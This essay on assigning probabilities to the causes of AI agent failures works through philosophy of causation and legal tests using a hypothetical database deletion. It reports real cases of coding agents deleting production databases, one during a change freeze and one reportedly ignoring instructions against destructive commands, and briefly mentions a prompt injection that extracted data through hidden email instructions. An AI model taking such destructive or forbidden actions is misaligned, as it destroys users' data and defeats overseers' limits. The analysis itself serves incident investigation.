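# Probabilistic attribution of the causes of past AI failures

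## What a causal claim about one past failure says

An artificial intelligence system may fail by deleting files that its user wanted to keep, cheating on a test, or breaking into a computer unrelated to its task. Developers, users, outside investigators and courts then propose causes, such as a badly worded request, a fault in the training, or a missing check. They often attach a probability to a proposed cause, either as a number or as a word such as "likely". Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers studied this practice, called causal attribution, long before anyone applied it to AI.

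In a hypothetical case, a company keeps a production database that its customers use and a staging copy for tests. An engineer asks a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on its own) to "clear out the old database", and the agent deletes the production database. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different outcomes. Agents delete the production database in 10% of runs when given this ambiguous instruction and in 3% when given a clear instruction that names the staging copy. The engineer's manager later writes in the incident log that the ambiguous instruction caused the deletion.

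Real agents have done worse. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

### Singular and general claims

The manager's sentence is a singular causal claim: it connects one particular event, the instruction that the engineer typed that day, with another, the loss of that database. "Ambiguous instructions cause deletions" is a general causal claim, about kinds of events. (Philosophers also write of "token" and "type" causation, the terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022).)

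The 10% rate is higher than the 3% rate, which supports the general claim, because probabilistic theories of causation start from the idea that causes raise the probabilities of their effects, all else being equal (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Probabilistic Causation*). Whether all else was equal needs checking, though. Microsoft (2026) warns that the software around a model may pass it details, such as the name of the working folder, that testers never think to hold constant. If every run with the clear instruction took place in a folder called "staging-tests", some of the difference between the rates may come from the folder.

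Even a clean comparison leaves the singular claim open. Suppose that in 5% of runs, whatever the wording of the instruction, the agent opens an outdated file that labels the production database as a test copy, and that it deletes the database in 60% of those runs. These deletions occur in 3% of all runs. They account for every deletion under the clear instruction and three in ten under the ambiguous one. The other seven in ten happen in runs where the agent never opened the file and would have left the database alone if the instruction had been clear. The overall deletion rates are the same as before, but the manager's sentence is true of the deletions where the agent never opened the file and doubtful of the rest. Someone has to look at the record of the company's run to find out which kind of deletion it was.

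In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Elliott Sober gives the example of Harry, who smoked and had a heart attack. Smoking causes heart attacks, but it does not follow that Harry's smoking caused his, because something else may have caused it. A singular causal claim can also be true without a matching general one. In another of Sober's examples, a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole. The kick lowers the ball's chance of going in, but the ball ricochets and drops in anyway, and the kick caused it to do so. Something similar could happen with an AI agent. A rule that the agent must read a list of databases before deleting anything might lower the overall rate of deletions, but in one run the list contains an error and the agent deletes the wrong database because it read the list. Anyone who compared failure rates with and without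 the rule would conclude that the rule was harmless.

Philosophers disagree about how closely singular and general causal claims are related. Hume and Mill thought general facts ground singular ones. David Lewis thought general claims only generalise over singular ones. Ellery Eells held that very little about either follows from the other. Christopher Hitchcock argued in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (1995) that the case for this independence is flawed.

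For someone investigating a failure, Sober's own compromise is the most useful position. His "Connecting Principle" is a rule about evidence, under which a stronger general causal relation gives better support to the singular claim. He measures strength by how much the factor changes the probability of the effect, averaged over background conditions. In the database case, this difference is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. He adds that one should calculate it among cases that share everything known about the case under investigation. So if the investigator knows from the log that the agent opened the outdated file, the relevant difference is zero.

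Sober's measure is good for ranking rival causes, but it is not the probability that any of them was the cause. In runs where the agent never opened the file, the difference is still only about 0.07, yet the singular claim that the ambiguity caused the deletion is certain, because no deletion would have happened without the ambiguity.

### But-for causes and contributing factors

The worked example relied on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. A but-for cause is a factor without which the failure would not have happened. According to Michael Moore's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking world mostly use this test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted.

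The engineer could have acted differently in more than one way. If the engineer had sent no instruction, the agent would have sat idle and the database would have survived. By that comparison, any instruction that sets off a failed run is a but-for cause of the failure, even a clear one. The manager presumably means that the engineer wrote an ambiguous instruction rather than a clear one. Some philosophers build such contrasts into the causal relation itself. On their view, it can be true that smoking a pack a day rather than not smoking caused Paul's cancer, but false that smoking one pack a day rather than two caused it. Whether or not they are right, a causal claim about a failed AI system is hard to test until someone states the alternative.

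The but-for test also gives odd results when a backup cause would have produced the same failure. Suppose the agent wiped the production database a moment before a faulty script would have done so. The data would have been lost even without the agent, so by this test the agent didn't cause the loss, but most people would still say that it did. The term "actual cause" covers both such cases and ordinary ones, and philosophers disagree about how to define it.

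More often, too many factors pass the test. Perhaps the agent had a password that let it delete anything, and the database software did not ask for confirmation. If either had been different, the data would have survived, so both are but-for causes, along with the ambiguity. The probabilities that each of several factors was a but-for cause therefore need not add up to 100%. Investigators tend to list them all as contributing factors, a looser label for any condition they think helped cause the failure. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, deny that absences, such as the missing confirmation step, are causes. An engineer doesn't need to settle that dispute to ask whether a confirmation step would have stopped the deletion.

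### Where in an AI system a cause can lie

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Developers set these probabilities indirectly by training the model. They adjust its internal numbers, first so that it predicts existing text well, and later so that outputs that receive a high score, or reward, become more likely. A model alone can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold (or harness), the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together.

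The random draws greatly affect what an agent does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, using three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then pursued a different strategy. Results still varied when the software always chose the most likely token, because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. It is therefore unsurprising if an agent deletes a database on one run and leaves it intact on the next, given the same prompt.

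*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors. The table lists where to look for causes in the database case, with safeguards in a separate row.

| Layer | What it is | A claim that puts the cause there |
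|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request for this task | The engineer did not say which database |
| System prompt | Standing text that the developer places before every request | The standing text discouraged questions |
| Model | The trained network that generates the text | Training rewarded finished tasks and gave nothing for stopping to ask |
| Scaffold | The software between the model and its tools | The scaffold cut off a warning before the model received it |
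| Tools and information | Commands, passwords, files | An outdated file labelled the production database as a test copy |
| Safeguards | Checks and limits outside the model | The database software did not ask a person to confirm |

The table deliberately omits "the agent misunderstood the request". Ezell and colleagues would class this as a cognitive error, a visible flaw in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted (they don't claim that it has a human-like mind). Such errors are closest to the harm in the causal chain, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so a report that stops at the misunderstanding omits what caused it.

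Causes can also lie where few people would look. One task in a public test of agents asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic grader expected it in a particular location. Anthropic notes that a competent agent could fail this task through no fault of its own. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on one such test differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments of computing resources.

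Accounts of a single event can focus on causes at different levels. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labeled as AI-generated, the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that it ignored instructions against destructive commands. Gizmochina described an access token with far broader permissions than anyone intended, and backups stored on the same volume as the data. According to Tom's Hardware,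 the founder wrote of "systemic failures" at the companies that supplied the services.

These accounts are compatible, and each could identify a but-for cause of the loss. A token with narrow permissions would presumably have stopped the command however the agent interpreted its task, and separate backups would have made the deletion only a nuisance. A claim that the task's wording caused the loss would require knowing what the agent would have done with different wording, which the reporting does not establish.

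### Chance and credence

"Probability" has more than one meaning, and people easily mix these meanings when they make causal claims about failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes among its main concepts a physical one, which applies to systems in the world whatever anyone thinks, and a person's degree of confidence. These are usually called chance and credence, and they can differ. *Probability and Chance* gives the example of forecasters making a mistake, so that everyone is confident a hurricane is coming when the chance of one may be very low.

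In the database case, the 10% is a chance. It depends on the model, its settings and the instruction, and would be 10% even if nobody had counted the deletions. Now suppose an investigator knows about the outdated file and how often the agent opens it, but has not yet read the log. Seven in ten deletions under the ambiguous instruction happen without the agent opening the file, so she should be 70% confident that this was one of them, and at least 70% confident that the ambiguity was a but-for cause. If she then learns from the log that the agent never opened the file, her confidence rises to nearly 100%; if she learns that it did, her confidence falls. The 70% is a credence because it changes with her evidence, even though the deletion itself has not changed. The 10% is also the chance of a different thing, a deletion given the instruction, whereas she is estimating the probability that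 a deletion which did occur would not have occurred without the ambiguity. This is called the probability of necessity, and the two rates alone are not generally enough to determine it.

### Cause, explanation, blame and repair

Even if the investigator becomes certain that the ambiguity was a but-for cause, she may not have explained the failure. To explain it, she has to pick out, from its many causes, those that answer the question someone asked. The ambiguity is a good answer to the question of why the agent deleted the production database instead of the staging copy. If customers ask why their data was not restored the next morning, the state of the backups is a better answer than the ambiguity.

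Whether someone caused a failure is a separate question from whether they are to blame for it. The engineer may have caused the deletion but deserve no blame if the company told staff that the agent would ask whenever a request was unclear. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier version of *Causation in the Law*, Tony Honoré explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are legally responsible for wrongs that their employees commit, while someone who did cause harm may not be liable if the law does not treat that kind of conduct as a ground of liability. Only human beings and legal persons such as companies can bear legal responsibility, so an AI agent can cause a loss without being liable for it.

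The best thing to fix may not be the cause. A perfect ban on ambiguous instructions would reduce the rate of deletions from 10% to 3%. Removing the agent's ability to delete the production database would reduce it to about zero, even if every investigator agreed that the wording was the cause. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose coding agent erased a live website and its database, made a similar distinction. Fortune (2026) identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev himself wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and execute the changes. Setting up the laptop correctly would have prevented that deletion, but not letting the agent do both would prevent others that start from different mistakes.

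Getting the singular claim right still matters, because repairs, liability and estimates of future risk depend on it. Engineers choose repairs by cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends retries and fallback tools when a tool breaks down, and better prompts when the model reasons badly, but warns that one visible failure often involves several of these categories in sequence. A claim for damages usually requires a causal link between someone's conduct and the loss. Ezell and colleagues discuss a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but they argue that outsiders would need the logs and the design of the defences to judge whether the fix is adequate and how much risk remains. The invented company needs its log for the same reason. If it blames and corrects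 only the wording without checking the log, it will keep losing its database in 3% of runs, every time because of a file it could easily have deleted.

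## Whether a past cause can have a probability

Before reading the log, the investigator in the database case is 70% confident that the ambiguous instruction was a but-for cause of the deletion. Her 70% is a credence, while the agent's 10% rate of deletions is a chance. An argument that draws on David Lewis's work concludes that the causal claim doesn't have a chance in this sense, or at least not one between 0 and 100%.

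### The argument from the fixed past

The first premise is that once an event is past, its chance is 0 or 1. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At 11:00 the chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42%. It falls to 26% by 11:30 after bad luck, rises to 78% by 11:45 after better luck, and is 100% from 11:49, when the walker reaches the centre. People who still say that the chance "was 42%" mean the chance at 11:00.

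Lewis derives the premise from a rule that he calls the Principal Principle. Someone who is sure that an outcome has chance x should believe in it to degree x, unless she has evidence that bears on the outcome more directly, such as the word of a witness who saw the coin land. Facts about history up to a given time do not count as direct evidence of this kind about chances at that time, so she may combine them freely with what she knows about those chances. Now let A be a past event and let X be the statement that its present chance is x. By the principle, her credence in A given both X and A must be x. By the ordinary laws of probability, her credence in A given A is 1. So x is 1. (Lewis allows for exceptions in worlds with time travellers or seers.)

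The second premise is that the past and the laws of nature settle whether one past event caused another. If so, the statement "the ambiguity caused the deletion" now has a chance of 0 or 1, just as the deletion does, and anyone who gives it 70% can only be reporting her own uncertainty. Lewis's theory supports this inference, because it defines the chance of a statement at a given time as the credence any reasonable person would have in it if she knew the whole history of the world up to then and how chances depend on history. If those facts settled the causal question, she would have no doubt left.

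The first premise is hard to reject for an event as ordinary as a deleted database. The second is easier to doubt, because a claim about a but-for cause is also a claim about a run that never happened.

### What a chancy system would have done

Robert Stalnaker illustrates this difference with two stories. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. In this case, we have little inclination to say that either is right.

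The log records whether the agent opened the outdated file, so that question has a definite answer even if the investigator hasn't seen it. There may be no definite answer about what the agent would have done with a clear instruction. The investigator's 70% depends on the assumption that if the agent left the file closed in the actual run, it would also have left it closed under the clear instruction. If opening the file is genuinely a matter of chance and comes after the instruction, that assumption isn't guaranteed to hold.

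In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek retells Stalnaker's stories and goes further, saying that both Tweedledee and Tweedledum are wrong about the untossed coin. He holds that "If the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false, even if the chance of tails is only one in a million. If a chance of 0.999999 were enough to make "it would land heads" true, then each toss in an imaginary series of 100 million would land heads, so they all would. But one should expect about 100 tails in such a series, and the chance of getting none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule the tosses would not all land heads. Hájek concludes that the rule is wrong.

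On this view, "if the instruction had been clear, the database would have survived" is false if the agent is chancy, because the agent would still have had a 3% chance of deleting the database. Hardly any but-for claim about such an agent would be true unless removing the factor would have made the failure impossible. Hájek thinks most such claims are fine to assert even though they are false.

A 2007 blog post, also titled *Most Counterfactuals are False*, gives a shorter argument for Hájek's view. If the database might have been lost anyway, it is false that it would have survived. The best reply denies this link between "might" and "would". In *Talking about worlds*, Mandelkern argues against the link using people's judgements of how confident they are. If you ask someone how confident she is that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads, she will probably say 50%. If the sentence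 were false, she ought to say 0%. An investigator who gives a percentage for what an agent would have done can make the same reply. Hájek could answer that people who say 50% are stating the chance of heads on a toss, and have no credence in the sentence about the untossed coin.

Stalnaker's own theory includes a principle called conditional excluded middle, which says that for any possible supposition, either a given outcome would have followed or it would not have. Ordinary speech seems to support it. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz point out that "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" sounds equivalent to "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as the principle predicts. They then consider 100 identical, indeterministic coins that nobody flips. According to the principle, if someone had flipped them, each coin either would have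 landed heads or would have landed tails. But nothing about the coins or the rest of the world could make one answer true for the first coin and another for the second. If there were such facts (Stalnaker calls them "counterfacts"), current physics would leave them out and nobody could ever discover them.

Stalnaker can avoid counterfacts by treating the sentence's meaning as indeterminate. Each way of making the sentence precise gives a definite answer, but the answers differ, so "heads or tails" is true although neither half is definitely true. Todd and colleagues reply that this still permits people to talk as if counterfacts existed. They also distrust the linguistic evidence. "No one who is here should leave" sounds equivalent to "Everyone who is here should stay", yet it does not follow that every act is either required or forbidden. Hájek also rejects counterfacts, in *Contra counterfactism*.

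The second premise faces a difficulty whether or not counterfacts exist. If they exist, they lie outside history and the laws, so history and the laws do not settle every but-for claim. If they don't exist, many but-for claims about chancy systems are false or indeterminate, and a 70% credence in such a claim needs some other explanation.

### Causation without a definite "would"

Lewis offers a way round the problem in his *Postscripts to "Causation"*. He defines causal dependence by comparing the effect's chance just after the cause occurs with the chance it would have had at that time without the cause. If the actual chance is much higher and both events occur, the earlier event is a cause of the later one, and no "probably" is needed. For example, someone who connects a bomb to a randomiser set to a very low chance causes the explosion if the bomb goes off.

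"Much lower" means lower by a large factor. Lewis counts falls from 100% to 10%, from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1% as equally good cases. In the database case, the clear instruction would have cut the chance of deletion from 10% to 3%, a factor of a little over three. Lewis doesn't say how large the factor has to be, so it is unclear whether the ambiguity counts as a cause under his theory. If the clear instruction had cut the chance to 0.1%, the ambiguity would count as a cause of every deletion that followed it.

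Some philosophers object that this counts too many events as causes, and Lewis illustrates their objection with an example. Suppose an effect had an 88% chance of happening after an earlier event, and would have had a 3% chance without that event. The objectors say there is a 97% probability that the effect would not have happened without the event, which would make the event a cause, and a 3% probability that the effect would have happened anyway, which would mean the event was not a cause. Lewis replies that this assumes a hidden fact about which kind of case it is. Earlier history and the laws of nature can't settle that fact, because the example assumes they leave the outcome to chance. Later history can't settle it either, because what happened after the event doesn't normally carry over to a situation where the event was absent. He would rather give up the intuition behind the objection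 than add a mysterious extra feature to the world.

Lewis's reply seems right for genuine chance. It means that a causal claim can be true or false even if there is no fact about what the agent would have done. The second premise then still holds, but with a different understanding of "cause" from the but-for test. However, Lewis concedes that the objection is sound if the apparent chance is what he calls "counterfeit", meaning that details too small for anyone to discover in advance predetermine the outcome. This concession matters a good deal for software.

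### Three readings of "70%"

"There is a 70% probability that the ambiguity caused the deletion" may express a degree of belief about a settled fact. The investigator means it this way, and her figure will change when she reads the log.

The same words may describe the chance that the outcome would have been different without the factor. With a clear instruction, the agent leaves the database alone in 97% of runs, so the figure should then be 97%. Reading the log does not change this figure, but it does depend on when the imagined run departs from the real one. If the agent has already opened the file, the database has a 40% chance of surviving, however the instruction is worded. If the instruction is clear and the agent does not open the file, the chance is 100%.

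The credence is lower than 97% because the deletion is evidence that the agent opened the file. The agent opens the file in 5% of all runs, but in 30% of the runs that end in deletion under the ambiguous instruction. An investigator who knows that the database is gone has to use the 30% figure. The 70% is a probability of a counterfactual and the 97% is a counterfactual probability, to use the two terms in the title of Hájek's *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014).

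A reader of an incident report may also take "70%" to mean that the ambiguity contributed 70% of the causation. Suppose that the agent's password and the missing confirmation step were but-for causes along with the ambiguity. If the three share the causation equally, the ambiguity gets 33%. If the investigator also lists the decision to use an agent at all, the ambiguity's share falls to 25%, although nothing about the run has changed. There is also no obvious reason to divide the causation equally. People do judge some causes to be greater than others, but a ranking doesn't give each cause a percentage. Joshua Goh, for example, discusses a case in which Sylvie and Bruno both fire balls at a jar, and argues that Lewis's final theory of causation fails to capture the thought that one shot may be more of a cause of the shattering than the other.

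In the database example, the ambiguity accounts for seven in ten of the deletions that follow it. This figure is a share of many failures, and does not support the idea that the ambiguity was seven-tenths of the cause of any one of them.

### Whether a language model is chancy

The software that draws a model's next token normally uses pseudo-random numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Engineers who restored the seed, the model, the input and the state of the servers could therefore repeat a run exactly in principle, though this may be hard in practice, so the agent's chances would be counterfeit by Lewis's standard.

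The 10% rate can still be objective. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* separates two of Lewis's claims, that the past is no longer chancy and that chance is incompatible with determinism. The argument from the fixed past needs only the first. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011) reserves the word "chance" for quantum physics but describes a movement among philosophers to recognise objective probabilities in deterministic systems. David Albert and Barry Loewer, for instance, defend the objectivity of the probabilities in statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. On such a view, it is an objective fact about the agent that about one seed in ten leads to a deletion.

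Determinism does change the dispute about what the agent would have done. If the seed and the rest of the machine's state fix the output, any fully specified imagined run has a definite outcome, with no need for counterfacts. The second premise then becomes much easier to accept, and the investigator's 70% can be a credence about something settled, as it appears to be.

Someone still has to specify the imagined run. Suppose the software takes its seed from the clock. A clear instruction would have taken the engineer a few seconds longer to type, so the agent would have started with another seed and perhaps opened the outdated file. An investigator could instead keep the original seed, but the new wording would change the token probabilities, so the same random numbers might select quite different tokens. The database might survive in one of these imagined runs and not in the other. Both answers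 would be correct, because they answer different questions, and knowing that the software is deterministic doesn't tell us which question the manager was asking. If the investigator has no reason to prefer one seed, it is natural to report that a clear instruction leaves the database intact in 97% of runs.

If the seed came from an indeterministic physical source, it would matter when the machine drew it. A seed drawn before the engineer typed the instruction would be part of the past, and one could still hold it fixed. If the machine drew the seed afterwards, the dispute about genuine chance would arise again.

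### Causes that raise and lower probabilities

Suppes defined causes by their effect on probabilities before Lewis did. *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984) summarises the theory, which he had published in 1970. An event B is a "prima facie cause" of A if it happens earlier and A is more probable given B than it is overall. In his data on cholera, 276 of 279 inoculated people (98.9%) escaped the disease, compared with about 92% of the whole sample, so inoculation is a prima facie cause of escaping it. A prima facie cause is "spurious" if B no longer affects the probability of A once one knows which of some earlier set of alternatives occurred, and genuine if there is no such set. If every run with a clear instruction took place in a test folder, and the wording made no difference among runs in the same folder, the wording would be a spurious cause of the lower deletion rate.

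These are averages, and Suppes admits that no claim about an individual follows deductively from them, but he thinks they can still be used as evidence. To estimate how long a particular man of forty-five will live, one starts with figures for men like him and revises the estimate as one learns about his health and ancestors. This supports treating a percentage for a single failure as a credence.

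Ellery Eells wanted a separate theory for single cases. His theory of general causes, as Hitchcock describes it, compares probabilities within background contexts and requires a cause to raise the probability of the effect in all of them. Ambiguous wording would fail this test, since it makes no difference to the probability of failure once the agent has opened the outdated file. For singular causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*, Eells uses only the context that actually obtained and follows the probability of the effect through time. If the probability rises when the suspected cause occurs and stays high until the effect, the effect happened because of that cause. If it falls and recovers only gradually, the effect happened despite the cause. If it doesn't change when the cause occurs, the effect happened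 independently of it.

Eells's background context includes other causes that do not depend on the suspected cause, even if they come after it. This gives sensible results in the database example. When the agent opens the file, the probability of deletion is 60% both before and after the engineer chooses the ambiguous wording, so the deletion is independent of the wording. When the agent leaves the file closed, the ambiguous wording raises the probability to about 7%, and the deletion happens because of the wording.

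The standard counterexample to all such theories is a cause that lowers the probability of its effect. In Deborah Rosen's version, a golfer slices the ball, and it hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The slice made the ball less likely to go in, but seems to have caused it to go in. Eells can say that the probability was low at the moment of the bad contact and rose as soon as the ball set off towards the tree, so the ball went in because of the slice. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that these are the natural probabilities to use, or that changing them would change anyone's judgement. Intuitions about such cases vary. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, uses the case of a squirrel that kicks a golf ball to introduce a question on which, she says, philosophers seem unable to agree.

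Lewis addresses the problem by considering intermediate events. He imagines someone throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work and produces the effect. Throwing the switch lowers the chance of the effect but raises the chance of an event partway through the unreliable process. Because the reliable system is off by then, that event raises the chance of the effect. For Lewis, a chain of events in which each raises the chance of the next is enough for causation. The same reasoning applies to the rule that made the agent read a faulty list of databases. The rule made the agent read the wrong entry, and the wrong entry made this deletion more likely.

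Tracing causation through chains makes very remote events count as causes. Lewis accepts that by writing a strong job recommendation he may become a cause of the deaths of people not yet born, because it alters who moves where and who marries whom. Likewise, an engineer who fixed an unrelated bug last year could be a cause of the deletion. The theory is therefore more useful for showing that a factor was among the causes than for showing that it belongs in an incident report.

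### Two meanings of "objective"

On Lewis's account of chancy causation, a causal claim can be objective in the sense that it is true independently of anyone's opinion. A but-for claim can also be objective in this sense if the agent's behaviour is deterministic and the claim specifies which run to imagine. In *Of Humean bondage*, Hitchcock doubts that there is a single causal relation to analyse, and he objects to the word "the" in the phrase "the objective relation". Events can be connected in several ways, each of them real. Two investigators may therefore disagree only in words if one means that the ambiguity was a but-for cause of the deletion and the other means that it raised the chance of deletion.

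A credence can also be objective in the sense that investigators who share the same evidence and method reach the same answer. In the database case, any investigator who knows the rates, has not seen the log, and assumes that the wording did not affect whether the agent opened the file should be at least 70% confident that the ambiguity was a but-for cause. An investigator who instead asks about a fresh run with a new seed will say 97%. If the investigators don't state their questions in their reports, the difference will look like a disagreement about the facts.

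Agreement of this kind depends on choices that the data don't determine. Suppes points out that anyone who has seen the results can usually construct an artificial earlier event that makes a real cause appear spurious. He suggests defining genuine causes relative to a fixed set of concepts, and he sees no natural point at which to stop refining the data. Two teams that begin with different lists of factors could therefore disagree about whether the same instruction was a genuine cause.

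Either kind of objectivity can exist without the other. If the log never recorded which files the agent opened, every investigator might blame the wording and be wrong in three cases out of ten. If the company had deleted the log, it could still be true that the outdated file was responsible, but no method would let anyone reach that answer with confidence.

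## Choosing the cause among many contributing factors

The investigator in the database case can get a sensible answer from the but-for test if the log is complete. In some other failures, the test gives the wrong answer even when the investigator knows everything that happened.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the company adds a monitor that flags destructive commands before they run, and a cut-off switch that stops any flagged command. Both are faulty when the agent sends a command to delete the production database, so the command runs and the data is lost. A working monitor would have flagged the command, but the faulty switch would still have let it through, and a working switch would not have stopped a command that the faulty monitor hadn't flagged. Repairing either part alone would not have saved the data, so by the but-for test neither fault caused the loss. Yet the data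 would have survived if both parts had worked, so it would be strange to conclude that the faults had nothing to do with the loss. Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination.

When two safeguards are missing, each can still be a but-for cause of the failure. The agent's unrestricted password and the missing confirmation step were both but-for causes, because fixing either one would have prevented it. The monitor and the switch only work as a pair, so adding just one would not have prevented the failure.

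The but-for test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same harm, which philosophers call preemption. For example, agent A deletes a database, and two seconds later agent B sends the same command and gets an error because there is nothing left to delete. Agent A plainly caused the loss, but it fails the test because agent B would have deleted the database anyway.

Trying to fix the test by describing the outcome more exactly, as a loss at 14:00:00, creates another problem. A slow network connection that delayed agent A's command by a second would also count as a cause of the loss, since without the delay the database would have been lost at 13:59:59. Any calculation of the probability that a factor was necessary has both problems, because it counts only but-for causes.

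### A necessary element of a sufficient set

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") as a replacement. A condition passes if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it.

The faulty monitor passes this test because the agent's command and the monitor's fault were together enough to produce the loss, whatever state the switch was in, and the command alone would not have been enough. The same reasoning applies to the faulty switch, so both faults are causes. This seems a better answer than the one the but-for test gives.

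Agent A's command also passes, because together with an intact database and a working password it was enough for the loss. Agent B's command is harder to exclude, because it and the password also guarantee that the data will be gone by 14:01, which the password alone does not. If "enough" means only "guarantees", agent B caused the loss as well. Wright needs a stronger meaning, in which the conditions must be enough to bring about the outcome through a process that actually ran to completion. Agent B's command did not complete such a process, because the database no longer existed when the command arrived.

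This gives the right verdict, but it relies on an understanding of how causes bring things about, which the test was supposed to supply. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright and the computer scientist Judea Pearl agree that causal sufficiency differs from logical sufficiency, but Wright distrusts attempts to capture it in equations. The paper argues that he is wrong and that equations can express the NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already given conditions under which one version of the test agrees with the definition he and Pearl proposed. All the examples the two had considered meet those conditions.

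### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl begin with a structural causal model: a list of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value given the others, and background conditions that set the starting values. In the monitor case, let M be 1 if the monitor works and 0 if it is faulty, let S be the same for the switch, and let L be 1 if the data is lost. Once the agent has sent its command,

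L = 1 − M × S.

To imagine a repair, one sets M or S to 1 by hand and works out L again.

The definition has gone through three versions. The simplest is the latest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A suspected cause, which may combine several facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
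2. Some change to the suspected cause would have removed the outcome, possibly while other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the other conditions.

The monitor's fault and the loss both happened, but setting M to 1 leaves L at 1 because S is still 0. Freezing S at its actual value makes no difference, because that value is 0. The monitor's fault therefore fails the second condition, and so does the switch's fault. The two faults together meet it, because setting both M and S to 1 makes L equal 0. Since neither fault meets it alone, the pair is the cause, and each fault is "part of a cause". Halpern remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

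In a model that contains only the two commands and the loss, the two agents' roles would be identical, and the pair of commands would count as the cause. Such a model leaves out the reason for picking agent A, which is that only agent A's command reached an intact database. Halpern deals with the same problem in a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. He adds variables for whose rock hits. Here the extra variables are DA, which is 1 if agent A's command deletes the database, and DB, which is defined the same way for agent B. DA is 1 whenever agent A sends its command. DB is 1 only if agent B sends its command and DA is 0. The data is lost if either variable is 1.

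In the actual run, DA was 1 and DB was 0. If we remove agent A's command and freeze DB at 0, nothing deletes the database, so the command passes the second condition and is an actual cause. If we remove agent B's command instead, DA is still 1 and the data is still lost. Freezing variables can't prevent the loss, because it only holds them at their actual values. Agent B's command is therefore not a cause or part of one.

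The frozen value describes an unlikely run in which agent B sends a valid command to delete an intact database and the database survives. The definition uses this run to isolate the effect of agent A's command.

The earlier versions let an investigator set other variables to values they never had, which made too many things count as causes. In Halpern's example, candidate A wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If the model includes a third candidate for whom nobody voted, the two people who voted against A become causes of A's victory under those versions. Allowing only actual values removes this result.

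The modified definition still has debatable consequences. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 were enough, the two together are the cause. If 80 were enough, only the larger polluter is a cause, although courts would typically want to hold that the smaller one contributed. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

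### Degree of responsibility

All these tests give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the factor. A factor that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, the result already depends on each vote for the winner, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before the result depends on a given vote, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

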